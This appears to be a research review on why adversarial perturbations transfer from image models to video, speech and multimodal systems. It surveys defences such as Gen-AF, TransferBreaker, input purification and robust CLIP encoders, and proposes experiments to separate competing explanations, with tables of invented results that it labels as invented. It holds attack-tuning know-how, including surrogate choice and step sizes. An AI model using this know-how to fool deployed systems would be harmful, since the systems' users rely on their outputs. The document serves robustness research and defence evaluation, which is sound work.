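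In 2025, Lu and colleagues extended this approach to video with the attacks described earlier on systems built from VideoMAE. The attacks almost always succeeded against AdaTAD, which shows how well they can transfer when the target was built from the surrogate itself. However, Zhang and colleagues' AudioCLIP results suggest that enough further training can remove the benefit of inheriting weights from the same model, at least for targeted attacks.

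### Similar pictures and similar goals

Two models can also become similar without sharing weights or design if they learn from similar data for similar goals. The I2V surrogates and targets both learned from labels, though the labels were different. Photographs and video frames are also both natural images and show many of the same things, such as people, balls and animals.

Tsuzuku and Sato's MNIST result shows that data can make a large difference even when the architecture stays fixed. Hwang and colleagues' comparison shows that training goals and methods can also make a large difference, even when all the models learn from ImageNet pictures. Neither study changes data and architecture independently across two modalities, so how much each contributes to I2V remains uncertain.

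Both studies also leave open how similar the datasets must be for perturbations to transfer. ImageNet and Kinetics have far more in common than either has with digits or spectrograms. Perturbations might transfer between a photograph model and a video model because both have learned which textures go with people and balls, or because natural pictures generally have smooth regions separated by edges. The second explanation would require much less overlap between the datasets.

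### Why do some perturbations affect people?

Researchers can also test transfer on people, whose architecture and training both differ from a network's. People share no weights with any network and didn't learn to see from labelled ImageNet photographs.

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations on a group of convolutional networks and showed the perturbed pictures to people for a fraction of a second. The viewers had to choose between two classes, and they made more mistakes than when the same perturbation was upside down. Flipping it keeps its size and the widths of its stripes, so these mistakes can't be due only to noise or the amount of fine detail. They must depend on how the perturbation lines up with the picture, or on which way up its own patterns are.

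Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in a 2023 study. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that an attack had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute this to complex statistical patterns in natural pictures that both people and networks are sensitive to, and consider the network's detailed architecture a less likely cause.

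These results count against the view that perturbations transfer only between models with the same architecture or inherited weights. They are much weaker evidence about why I2V is so effective. People showed only a slight preference when forced to choose between two pictures, which is a much smaller effect than misclassifying three-quarters of clips. A person who picks one picture as more cat-like may also still see that neither shows a cat. Shared patterns in natural pictures could produce the small effect on people, while similar architecture or inherited weights could add most of the effect on networks.

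The human visual system also partly resembles a convolutional network, because cells in its early stages respond to edges in small patches of the scene, as the network's first filters do. The human results could therefore support the low-level explanation. But the patterns that Veerabadran and colleagues describe may be more complex than edges, and a perturbation that makes a picture look slightly more like a cat probably affects more than the earliest stage of vision.

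### When architecture and features explain the same result

Inheriting weights is one way for models to come to share features, so it doesn't generally conflict with the shared-features explanation. If a video model keeps an image model's edge detectors and a perturbation disturbs them in both, the low-level explanation correctly describes how the attack works, and inheritance explains why the detectors match. But we can't conclude from this transfer that images and videos lead separately trained models to the same features.

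Architecture can work in the same way, as Wei and colleagues suggest. It can also help a perturbation transfer between networks whose features differ. Suppose one filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and another doubles each pixel and subtracts the neighbours on both sides. On a row that brightens steadily, such as 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, the first filter gives 10 everywhere, while the second gives 0 away from the ends. The first detects any change in brightness, and the second thin lines. Yet both respond more strongly to stripes one pixel wide than to any other wave, with gains of 2 and 4, so the same perturbation disturbs both.

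Defenders of the low-level explanation could count sensitivity to fine stripes as a shared low-level feature. This would make the explanation very hard to refute, because any pattern that disturbs the early layers of two networks would count as a shared feature. To avoid this, researchers have to name the feature before they run the attack, as Su and colleagues did with edges.

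## What would shared low-level features mean for defence?

Many developers fine-tune a public model for a private video or speech system and keep the new weights secret. How much this protects them depends on why perturbations transfer.

If shared low-level features cause the transfer, keeping a model secret gives little protection. An attacker could use any public image model as a surrogate, because it would have much the same edge and texture detectors as the private system. Changing only the later layers would do little, since the perturbation would already have distorted their input. Hardening the early layers, so that small perturbations barely change their output, should help with every kind of input that passes through them. If inherited weights are the cause, training from fresh random weights should stop most of the transfer. If architecture is the cause, fresh weights wouldn't help,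 but a different type of network should.

Most tests of defences that bear on these predictions concern models fine-tuned from a public one, where the attacker has the original.

### Fine-tuned image encoders

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, fine-tuned public ResNet-18 encoders on six image datasets. The encoders came from ten different methods of training without labels. The attacks were universal perturbations with a budget of 10/255, mostly computed on the public encoder that the defender had started from.

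The first tests used two existing defences, and both left the average attack success rate above 50 per cent. One was adversarial training of the new output layer alone. Its result fits the prediction that changing only the later layers gives little protection, but it fits the inherited-weights explanation equally well, because everything below the output layer was an exact copy of the attacker's model. The other was distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the original's outputs. If the new models started from fresh weights, imitation alone can pass on a weakness, and a developer who wants to prevent this would have to avoid imitating the old model as well as copying it.

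Their own defence, Gen-AF, changes the whole network in two stages:

1. Train the encoder and the classifier on perturbed images, with a learning rate 50 times lower for the encoder. An extra loss term keeps the distances between the features of different images about the same with and without perturbations.
2. Measure how much each layer contributes to robustness, retrain the least important fifth of the layers on clean images and freeze the rest.

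On one encoder and dataset, clean accuracy was 62.81 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 50.79 per cent after a standard form of adversarial training called TRADES, and 68.69 per cent with Gen-AF. Gen-AF's accuracy was 65.48 per cent under Ban and Dong's attack, which targets the low-level layers.

It is hard to judge how much the Gen-AF defence reduces accuracy on clean images. When encoders were trained and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy for all ten training methods, by 2 to 16 points. When encoders were trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on a set of animal pictures, it raised clean accuracy by 19 to 31 points. A defence is unlikely to improve clean accuracy that much, so the models without Gen-AF were probably trained less thoroughly, which would hide some of the accuracy loss Gen-AF causes.

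Protection also varied widely. On a 20-class version of ImageNet, Ban and Dong's attack reduced one defended model's accuracy from 84.40 to 14.20 per cent and another's only from 86.21 to 86.14 per cent. The two models' encoders had the same architecture and were trained on the same images by different methods, so architecture alone can't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues also found it easier to defend against perturbations from an encoder trained on a different dataset than from one trained on the same dataset, which again suggests that training matters. Their main experiments used only attacks computed on public encoders, so they establish protection only against transferred attacks.

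### Fine-tuned speech recognisers

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) studied the same situation in speech recognition and also attacked the defended models directly. They fine-tuned four public recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attack noise was at least 27 dB quieter than the speech. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100 per cent.

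Perturbations computed on the public models raised the average error rate of the fine-tuned ones from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish speech lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five points, to about 82 per cent. Further training on sound did end the transfer with AudioCLIP, but those attacks were targeted.

TransferBreaker adds three things to fine-tuning:

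- perturbations computed on the frozen public model, with the correct transcript as the label
- perturbations computed from the gradients of the public model and the model in training together
- a penalty on the distance between the new model's features for perturbed speech and the public model's features for the same speech without the perturbation

Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning reduced the error rate under transferred attack to 42.8 per cent, and TransferBreaker reduced it to 27.8 per cent. On clean speech, the error rates were 20.3 and 18.9 per cent respectively, and TransferBreaker's was 2.5 points higher than that of undefended fine-tuning. For the medium version of Whisper, each pass through the training data took 5.20 hours instead of 0.42.

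The table shows how TransferBreaker's error rate rises as the attacker's surrogate gets closer to the defended model.

| Attack computed on | Whisper, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Public model | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| Attacker's own TransferBreaker model, other data | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
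| Attacker's own TransferBreaker model, same data | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| The defended model itself | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

The defence therefore works mainly against attackers who have only the public model. Against attacks computed on the defended model, it scored within 0.6 points of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning in all four cases.

The defended models kept the public model's architecture and started from its weights, yet most of the transfer from it disappeared. Sharing these is therefore not enough for strong transfer if later training changes how the model responds to the perturbations. The penalty pulls the defended model's features towards those of the public model, but it reduced transfer. For Whisper in Polish, the error rate under attack was 28.4 per cent without the penalty and 24.2 per cent with it. Similar features evidently don't guarantee transfer if training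 keeps the perturbation from changing them.

### Cleaning the input

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and try to remove the perturbation before the model processes the input. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) applies this defence to ImageBind, the model with a shared embedding space. In the paper's set-up, ImageBind turns a picture into a vector, a second model generates a new picture from that vector, and a classifier labels the new picture. The attacker computes the perturbation on ImageBind itself, so the experiment does not test transfer.

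The defence passes the picture through a variational autoencoder, which compresses it to a short code and rebuilds it with slight random variation. It does this ten times and takes the most common label. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures with each label.

| Defence | Correct label, no attack | Correct label, attack | Attacker's label, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 0 | 62 |
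| JPEG compression | 37 | 25 | 0 |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 36 | 32 | 0 |
| Mirror image | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, one version | 43 | 22 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, vote of ten | 46 | 43 | 0 |

Even mirroring the image stopped the attacker from getting the chosen label, but recovering the correct label was harder. Most of the autoencoder's advantage came from the vote, and with a single version it did slightly worse than JPEG compression. Akbarian and colleagues didn't combine the simpler transformations with a vote, so the autoencoder may not be necessary. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that random image transformations are surprisingly good at restoring a model's normal behaviour.

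They also let the attacker optimise through the autoencoder. No attack reached the required similarity to the chosen label within 3,000 steps, whereas attacks without the autoencoder generally needed fewer than 1,000. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because some defences look strong only because they obscure the gradient, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018. An attacker might get a clearer gradient here by averaging over many random reconstructions. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the protection from such preprocessing as typically partial once attackers adapt to it.

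Purification did worse on speech. When Nafez and colleagues put a diffusion-based purifier in front of Whisper in Portuguese, it cut the error rate under transferred attack from 83.6 to 54.4 per cent but raised the rate on clean speech from 12.5 to 29.4 per cent. With TransferBreaker, the error rate was 21.7 per cent under attack and 15.1 per cent on clean speech.

These results don't favour any of the three explanations. A purifier removes fine detail from the input, which should weaken a perturbation whether it works through shared features, inherited weights or architecture.

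### Does robustness carry over from images to video?

If hardened early layers help any model that uses them, adversarial training on photographs should protect a video model built from the resulting weights. There appears to be no direct test of this in the literature, but some experiments come close.

One defence hardens CLIP's image encoder, which many vision-language models contain. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduces FARE, a method that fine-tunes the encoder so that it gives a perturbed picture nearly the same vector as the original encoder gave the clean one. Developers can then swap the hardened encoder into an existing system. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, LLaVA almost completely failed with the ordinary encoder but kept part of its performance with hardened encoders. A video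 language model that encodes its frames with CLIP might also benefit.

This protection can reduce accuracy. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that FARE lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, by about 45 points, and that an older method, TeCoA, lowered it by about 50. The protection also covers only inputs that pass through the hardened encoder. CLIP has a separate encoder for text, which *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) hardens separately. Because FARE and TeCoA adjust the whole image encoder, their success doesn't show that its early layers were the weak point.

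It is less clear what happens when training on video changes the hardened weights. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuned image classifiers inherit weaknesses from ImageNet models, and attributed this to inherited non-robust features. Robustness might also survive fine-tuning, but a video model can acquire weaknesses that an image model doesn't have.

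Suppose an image network has an edge filter w that gives 30 for a clean picture, and no allowed perturbation changes this by more than 3. Inflating the filter across two frames gives two copies of w/2, which together still give 30 for a still clip of that picture and still change by at most 3. If training on video then turns the copies into w/2 and −w/2, the filter detects motion instead, and its clean response to a slow scene might be only 1. A perturbation that lowers w's response by 3 on the first frame and raises it by 3 on the second changes the filter's response by −1.5 − 1.5 = −3, from 1 to −2. The largest possible change is still 3, but it now reverses the sign of the response. Adversarial training on single pictures could not have prepared the later layers for this.

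Experiments on video are consistent with this concern. In *Can't Fool Me*, Choudhary, Goyal and Sahu (2021) attacked a video transformer, which scored 72.9 per cent on the perturbed inputs. Extending defences designed for images raised the score to 82 per cent, and adding a method that regularises the model's attention over time raised it to 91 per cent. They reused the image defence methods but not the weights of a hardened image model. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) did test an adversarially trained image model on video, but on the natural changes between neighbouring frames rather than on an attack. It found a gain of only about 3 per cent over models of similar clean accuracy.

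Adversarial training directly on video can greatly reduce accuracy on clean clips. In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal (2022) started with an action-recognition network that scored 92.3 per cent on clean UCF-101 clips and about 2 per cent under attack. Training it on the strongest attacks at a budget of 8/255 reduced clean accuracy to 28.8 per cent and raised accuracy under attack to between 9.39 and 20.5 per cent, depending on the attack's budget. Training on weaker attacks generally gave higher accuracy on both clean and attacked clips than training on the strongest ones. The test attacks were computed on the defended model, so the same training might work better against transferred attacks.

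Starting from the weights of an adversarially robust image model could reduce the compute needed for training. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) found that such models matched or outperformed ordinary ones after fine-tuning on 12 classification tasks, object detection and segmentation. That comparison measured accuracy on unperturbed inputs, not whether the fine-tuned models remained robust.

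### What to test now

While the cause is unsettled, an evaluator of a video or multimodal system should include attackers who would succeed under each explanation.

| Surrogate | What a successful attack would mean for the developer |
|---|---|
| Public image models unrelated to the system, both convolutional networks and transformers | Secret weights don't protect the system, even if it has no public ancestor |
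| Every public encoder or base model from which the developer built the system | Fine-tuning has not removed inherited weaknesses |
| A model that the evaluator trains with the same defence | The defence depends on the attacker not copying it |
| The system itself, including any purifier | An attacker who obtains the weights can defeat the defence |

For the unrelated image models, I2V's objective is a better choice than plain repeated steps on the surrogate's own labels, because those steps tend to overfit. Larger surrogates are worth including because *Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues* found that success against video models increased with the size of the image model. Every attack should be tested alongside random noise of the same size, because a system that fails under noise has a different problem from one that fails only under attack.

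Attacks on the system itself need careful tuning. Kinfu and Vidal found that the best step size for a video attack was about 0.2(ε + 1), which is 1.8 pixel units when the perturbation budget ε is 8. Much smaller or larger steps produced weak attacks, which would make a poor defence look good. If the system has a random purifier, the evaluator should optimise the attack through it and average the gradient over several runs.

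In a multimodal system, the evaluator should perturb each input separately and then all of them together, because hardening the image encoder does not change the audio and text encoders. The evaluator should also test clean accuracy on unfamiliar data as well as the developer's own, because CLIP lost so much accuracy on ImageNet-A. A larger sample makes the measured success rate more precise. For a rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 clips and about 5 with 400.

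Evaluators should also read some of the wrong outputs. In one example from Nafez and colleagues, Whisper transcribed a perturbed Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. The transcript was fluent, so someone who saw only that would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

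## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

Most existing studies compare models that differ in several ways at once. I2V's best surrogate, ResNet-101, shares an architecture type with its targets' backbones, was trained on similar images and may derive from the same pretrained model. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train video models that share only some of these properties with the surrogate.

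### Eight kinds of video model

Suppose the surrogate is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet from random weights, and the targets are video models that name the action in Kinetics clips. The targets vary in three ways:

- the architecture is either a ResNet extended along time or a video transformer
- the initial weights are either those of a trained image model or random
- the early layers learn either from ordinary clips or from altered ones

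With two options for each, there are eight kinds of target.

The altered clips should have different low-level patterns but the same content. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) used a suitable method on pictures in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a picture as a sum of waves from broad to fine. They then swapped the strengths of the broad and fine waves and turned the result back into a picture. Smooth areas become fine, regular texture, but the picture keeps all its information and its label.

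Swapping the low and high spatial frequencies in MNIST and ImageNet training images largely reversed which frequencies the networks were sensitive to. An ordinary ImageNet network changes its answer after a small change to the low frequencies but only after a much larger change to the high ones. The network trained on swapped images showed roughly the reverse pattern. Both networks had the same architecture, so much of this sensitivity must come from the training data.

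Researchers would then train each target in four steps:

1. Set the initial weights.
2. Train the whole network to name actions, using either ordinary clips or clips with every frame flipped.
3. Freeze the early layers and return the later layers to their initial weights.
4. Train the later layers on ordinary clips.

A ResNet's weights don't fit a transformer, so a video transformer that starts from an image model has to start from an image transformer. The transformer targets therefore test whether starting from any ImageNet model helps the attack transfer, while the ResNet targets test whether starting from the surrogate's own weights helps. The researchers should also attack the same eight kinds of target with an image transformer as the surrogate. Otherwise, if video transformers are harder to fool than video ResNets, that difference will look like an effect of matching architectures.

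Before any attack, CKA should be used to check that early layers trained on flipped clips are less similar to the surrogate's early layers than those trained on ordinary clips are. Otherwise, flipping has not reduced the similarity as intended. The targets should also be about equally accurate on clean video, because a less accurate model may be easier to fool. If early layers trained on flipped clips process ordinary clips poorly, a milder alteration would be better.

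The closest existing experiment is Hwang and colleagues' comparison of image models, but they did not vary architecture and training independently. Their models with the same architecture but different training methods also differed in starting weights and settings.

### A matched noise control

Each target receives I2V perturbations with ε = 16/255. The researchers should choose the attacked layer and the number of steps beforehand, using models that are not part of the experiment. The result for each kind of target is its excess transfer:

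excess transfer = attack success rate − success rate of matched noise

Plain random noise would be a poor comparison because a network's tolerance of noise depends on the noise's frequency. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), an ordinary network was more robust to low-frequency noise, while networks trained on noisy or adversarial images were more robust to high-frequency noise. A perturbation could therefore cause more errors than plain noise merely by using the frequencies the target is most sensitive to.

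Researchers can turn a perturbation into matched noise by writing it as a sum of waves, shifting each wave by a random distance without changing its strength, and adding the waves up again. Each wave's shift should be the same in every frame and colour channel, which preserves the flicker and the colours. The noise has the same frequencies as the perturbation but no longer lines up with the picture.

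Matching the size of the perturbation is harder. If the perturbation changes nearly every pixel by the full 16 steps, the values in the shifted version will follow a bell curve, and about a third of them will exceed 16 in either direction. Clipping those values to 16 reduces the root-mean-square change from 16 to about 11.5 steps. The researchers should therefore run two controls, one clipped to the 16-step budget and a stricter one left unclipped, with the same root-mean-square change as the perturbation.

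### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how much excess transfer from the ResNet surrogate each explanation would predict if it were the only cause. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Target | Initial weights | Early layers' clips | Low-level features | Architecture | Inherited weights | Invented result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Surrogate's | Ordinary | High | High | High | 62 |
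| ResNet | Surrogate's | Flipped | Low | High | Medium | 40 |
| ResNet | Random | Ordinary | High | High | Low | 50 |
| ResNet | Random | Flipped | Low | High | Low | 28 |
| Transformer | Image transformer's | Ordinary | High | Low | Low | 36 |
| Transformer | Image transformer's | Flipped | Low | Low | Low | 14 |
| Transformer | Random | Ordinary | High | Low | Low | 34 |
| Transformer | Random | Flipped | Low | Low | Low | 12 |

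The "medium" applies to a ResNet whose later layers start from the surrogate's but whose early layers have moved away from the surrogate's.

In the invented example, the perturbations might fool the first target on 75 per cent of clips, while matched noise might fool it on 13 per cent, an excess of 62 points. Training the early layers on flipped clips lowers the excess by 22 points in every case. Among the targets that start from random weights, using a transformer instead of a ResNet lowers it by 16 points. Starting from the surrogate's weights adds 12 points for a ResNet, and starting from another image model's weights adds 2 for a transformer. All three explanations would then be partly right, and low-level features would contribute the most.

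The last target still has an excess of 12 points, although it doesn't share architecture, weights or early-layer data with the surrogate. Similar training could explain this excess, since every target's training ends with labelled, ordinary video that shows many of the same things as ImageNet. If similar training were the only cause, all eight results would be high. To test the effect of similar training, the researchers would also have to vary the training goal, for example by adding targets that first learn to fill in hidden parts of clips.

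In practice, the effects may not be additive. If flipping the clips reduced transfer by 40 points for ResNets but not at all for transformers, low-level features would matter only when the later layers are also similar. Averaging over the eight targets would hide this difference.

The comparison between ResNets and transformers is the hardest to interpret, because changing the architecture also changes the features a network learns. A transformer that cuts frames into patches may learn different low-level features from a ResNet even when both train on the same clips, so low transfer to it could be due to those features or to the rest of the architecture. A hybrid, in which a few ResNet layers feed a transformer, would help separate the two. Hwang and colleagues included an image model of this kind, R26+ViT-S, among their 69. If perturbations from the ResNet surrogate work as well on a video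 version of the hybrid as on a video ResNet, the difference in transfer between ResNets and transformers probably comes from the early layers.

### Swap the early layers of a finished model

A test that needs less compute starts with one trained video ResNet. Researchers replace its first block with that of a model trained on flipped clips, freeze that block, retrain the rest on ordinary clips, and measure the excess transfer again.

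Any swap disrupts the network, and so does retraining. As a control, the researchers should also swap in the first block of a model trained on ordinary clips but started from different random weights, and retrain for just as long. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the excess falls from 60 to 30 points with the flipped block and to 55 with the control block. Then 25 of the 30 points lost are due to what the early layers learned. If both blocks had the same effect, matching early filters would not be necessary for transfer.

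Repeating the swap with the first two blocks, and then the first three, would show how deep the relevant features lie. Since I2V works best on middle layers, the largest drop may not come from the first block.

The test can miss a real effect because the retrained layers may undo the swap. For example, if the original block outputs two edge maps and the new one outputs their sum and difference, the next layer can recover the two maps. Transfer would then persist even though the filters no longer match. An unchanged result would therefore be evidence that transfer doesn't require matching filters, but it could still require shared low-level information.

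### Remove a frequency band from the training data

A target trained on clips without fine detail can't have learned features that depend on that detail. Researchers could remove a band of frequencies from all the training clips, train the target on what remains, and attack it with perturbations confined to the missing band. They could then compare its excess transfer with that of a target trained on complete clips.

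Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, show how to confine a perturbation to a band:

FreqMask(δ) = IDCT(m · DCT(δ))

IDCT turns the waves back into a picture. The mask m multiplies each wave's strength by 1 to keep it or by 0 to remove it. The attack computes its gradient through this operation, so it searches only among the waves that the mask keeps. In a 299 × 299 pixel picture, the 128 × 128 broadest waves are 18.3 per cent of the total.

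A narrow band also gives the attacker fewer options, which could by itself weaken the attack. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared bands of broad, middle and fine waves with a random selection of equally many waves. At a budget of 16/255, the broad waves always worked better than the others, so the bands differ in effectiveness to begin with. The video experiment should therefore compare each band's effectiveness before and after that band is removed from the training data. It should also include a target trained without a different band of the same size, because removing any band could change how easily the target makes mistakes.

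Two studies have run parts of this test on images. In one, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed three-quarters of the frequency components from the CIFAR-10 images, keeping the lowest 16 × 16 of 32 × 32, and trained a DenseNet-121 on the result. The network became insensitive to the missing frequencies, but its accuracy on the original images was only about 3 percentage points lower than normal. A network first trained on the complete images also lost its sensitivity to those frequencies after a few more epochs of training on the filtered ones. They measured the smallest perturbation that fooled each network and did not test transfer, but a perturbation can hardly transfer to a network that is insensitive to its frequencies.

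Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, measured transfer between ordinary models and models trained on only the low or only the high spatial frequencies of images, with a perturbation limit of about 8/255. Perturbations computed on the ordinary model lowered the accuracy of the high-frequency models to about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, 20 per cent on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 per cent on a ten-class version of ImageNet. These accuracies hardly changed with the width of the frequency band used in training. Perturbations computed on the high-frequency models transferred less well to the ordinary model as the band became narrower.

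Their set-up is flawed for this purpose because, when they attacked a filtered model, the filter stayed in front of it and removed the missing frequencies from the perturbation. Transfer in those frequencies was therefore impossible, whatever the model had learned. The attacks on the ordinary model avoid this problem, but the narrower bands also gave the attacker fewer waves, and the experiment did not include a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen waves. A video experiment should filter only the training clips and give the trained target model unfiltered ones.

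If transfer in the missing band disappears, that is strong evidence against architecture alone causing it, because the architecture hasn't changed. The same result is weaker evidence for shared low-level features, since a late layer can also depend on fine detail. The experiment should use full-size frames because Sharma and colleagues found that their results did not carry over to CIFAR-10's small images.

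### Train a video model on relabelled clips

The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that perturbations of photographs contain patterns that a new image classifier can learn from. A video version would test whether perturbations from an image model contain patterns that a video model can use.

ImageNet has no action labels, so the researchers first need a way to push a clip towards a particular action. They could train a linear classifier to predict the action from the image model's features, averaged over the frames. The experiment would then run as follows:

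1. For each clip, take the next action in the list as the new label.
2. Perturb the frames until the linear classifier outputs the new label.
3. Train a video model from random weights on the perturbed clips and their new labels.
4. Test it on ordinary clips with their true labels.

Guessing among 400 actions would give an accuracy of 0.25 per cent. A model that learned only from the visible content would do worse, because it would give the shifted labels. An accuracy of even a few per cent would therefore show that the image model's perturbations contain patterns that also predict actions in ordinary video.

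For the control, the researchers would replace each perturbation with matched noise and keep the new labels. They should also try a video architecture unlike the image model's. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the architecture to check that their dataset did more than encode the original model's weights.

A positive result would not prove that these patterns cause I2V's success. The linear classifier learns from action labels, which I2V does not use, so its perturbations may contain patterns that I2V does not affect. Repeating the experiment with several video architectures would show whether those that learn most from the relabelled clips are also those that I2V fools most often. The patterns could also come from any layer, so the experiment tests for shared features in general, not low-level ones specifically.

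A poor result would also be ambiguous, because the visible action is repeated in every frame and may be so much easier to learn than the faint pattern that the model never learns the pattern.

### Use an untrained surrogate

I2V needs no labels, so it can run on a network with random weights. If the resulting perturbations still fool video models more often than matched noise does, transfer does not require a trained surrogate, and architecture becomes a more likely cause. Tsuzuku and Sato's single-wave perturbation, made without a surrogate, already suggests this.

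An experiment should compare, as surrogates, a trained ResNet-50, several untrained copies with different random weights, and untrained transformers. Suppose the trained ResNet had an excess transfer of 50 points and the untrained copies had 35 (invented numbers). Then up to 70 per cent of the excess could occur without anything learned from photographs. If the untrained transformers did as well as the untrained ResNets, that part would not depend on matching architectures.

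A failure to transfer from an untrained network is easy to misread, because a deep network with random weights may give nearly the same features for every picture, leaving the attack little to change. The researchers should first check that the attack lowers the untrained network's own cosine about as much as it lowers the trained one's. They could also shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys the patterns they form.

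Success would not rule out low-level features either, because a random 3 × 3 filter also responds to edges and fine texture, though less selectively than a trained one. It would show only that the surrogate does not need to learn its low-level features.

### Compare many pairs of models

The tests so far require training new models. A regression can also use existing ones. For surrogate i and target j, the researchers would fit

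Tᵢⱼ = sᵢ + vⱼ + b₁ · CKAᵢⱼ + b₂ · archᵢⱼ + b₃ · lineageᵢⱼ + error

T is the excess transfer, s is how well the surrogate's perturbations work in general, and v is how vulnerable the target is in general. CKA measures how similar the two models' early layers are, and arch is the number of design choices on which the models differ. Lineage is 1 if one model started from the other's weights or both started from the same weights, and 0 otherwise. If low-level features matter, b₁ should stay positive with the other terms included. If architecture matters, b₂ should be negative, and if inherited weights matter, b₃ should be positive.

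The terms s and v are the main controls, because some models are better surrogates or easier targets whatever they are paired with. The researchers should also test the equation on models that were not used to fit it. Klause and Bunzel compared 20 convolutional networks and set aside a fifth of their data for testing, but the same networks could appear in both the training and test sets. Their decision tree also received each network's number of layers, which it could have used to identify individual networks.

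The tree's predictions were good only for attacks whose success rates varied little. For the untargeted versions of FGSM and projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps, its squared error was 19 per cent larger than if it had always guessed the average. The success rates themselves are also in some doubt, because projected gradient descent averaged 75 per cent for targeted attacks and 46 per cent for untargeted ones, although a targeted attack should be harder.

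Huang and colleagues' results show why these experiments should account for lineage. During their attack, they tracked how far features moved from their clean values in BLIP-2, the image model used as the surrogate, and in four target video language models. The surrogate's feature movement over the attack correlated above 0.90 with that of every target. The correlation was slightly lower for Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the two targets that the attack fooled least often. They concluded that a higher correlation indicates better transfer. But the other two targets reuse parts of BLIP-2, which would raise both the correlation and the success rate. Four targets are too few to separate these effects.

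Adding more models won't solve the problem if similar architectures always come with similar features. The regression needs pairs that break this link, such as two ResNets, one trained on ordinary clips and the other on flipped clips. If a shared architecture helps transfer by producing shared features, adding CKA to the equation will shrink b₂ towards zero, even though architecture is the underlying cause. But CKA measures shared features only roughly, while the list of design choices is exact, so b₂ may also include some of the effect of shared features. Fitting the equation with and without each term would show how much the conclusions depend on which terms are included.

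### Photographs against spectrograms

Images and video have so much in common that even a clear result might not apply to other modalities. A harder test would train two networks with the same architecture, such as ResNet-50, one on photographs and the other on spectrograms. Both would take greyscale inputs of the same size and start from separate random weights. The starting weights need checking, because an image model's weights would fit the spectrogram network unchanged, and a developer might reuse them to save time.

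The researchers would use I2V on the photograph network to perturb spectrograms, then test the perturbed spectrograms on the spectrogram network. If the 0–255 scale covers 80 decibels, a budget of 16 steps lets the attack change each cell's loudness by up to 5 decibels. Testing the spectrograms directly avoids converting them to sound, which complicated Koerich and colleagues' experiment.

Both networks have the same architecture, so transfer alone would not settle the matter. The researchers need three surrogates:

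| Surrogate | What it has in common with the spectrogram network |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs | Architecture, and any low-level features that photographs and spectrograms both produce |
| ResNet-50 trained on flipped photographs | Architecture, but probably fewer learned low-level features |
| Untrained ResNet-50 | Architecture only, apart from the responses of random filters |

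If ordinary photographs give a clearly better surrogate than flipped ones, shared low-level features are the likely reason, since the labels, architecture and amount of training are the same. If all three surrogates do equally well and beat matched noise, architecture is enough to explain the transfer. If none beats the noise, transfer from images to video probably depends on something photographs share with video but not with sound.

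Results from the flipped photographs could be misleading if spectrograms contain many fine, regular patterns, such as closely spaced overtones. The researchers should first compare the spatial frequencies in all three sets of pictures. They should also run the attack in the other direction, from spectrograms to photographs, in case one of the networks is a poor surrogate.

### How many clips and how many models?

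For a success rate p measured on n clips, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 75 per cent and 400 clips, this is √(0.75 × 0.25/400), or 2.2 percentage points. With the 101 clips that Wei and colleagues used from UCF-101, it is 4.3 points. Excess transfer is less precise because the success rate for noise is also an estimate. If the attack succeeds on 75 per cent of 400 clips and noise on 13 per cent, the standard error is about 2.7 points, assuming the two results are independent. It is smaller if the same clips tend to fail under both.

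Suppose the true success rates for two kinds of target are 75 and 65 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.10² ≈ 330

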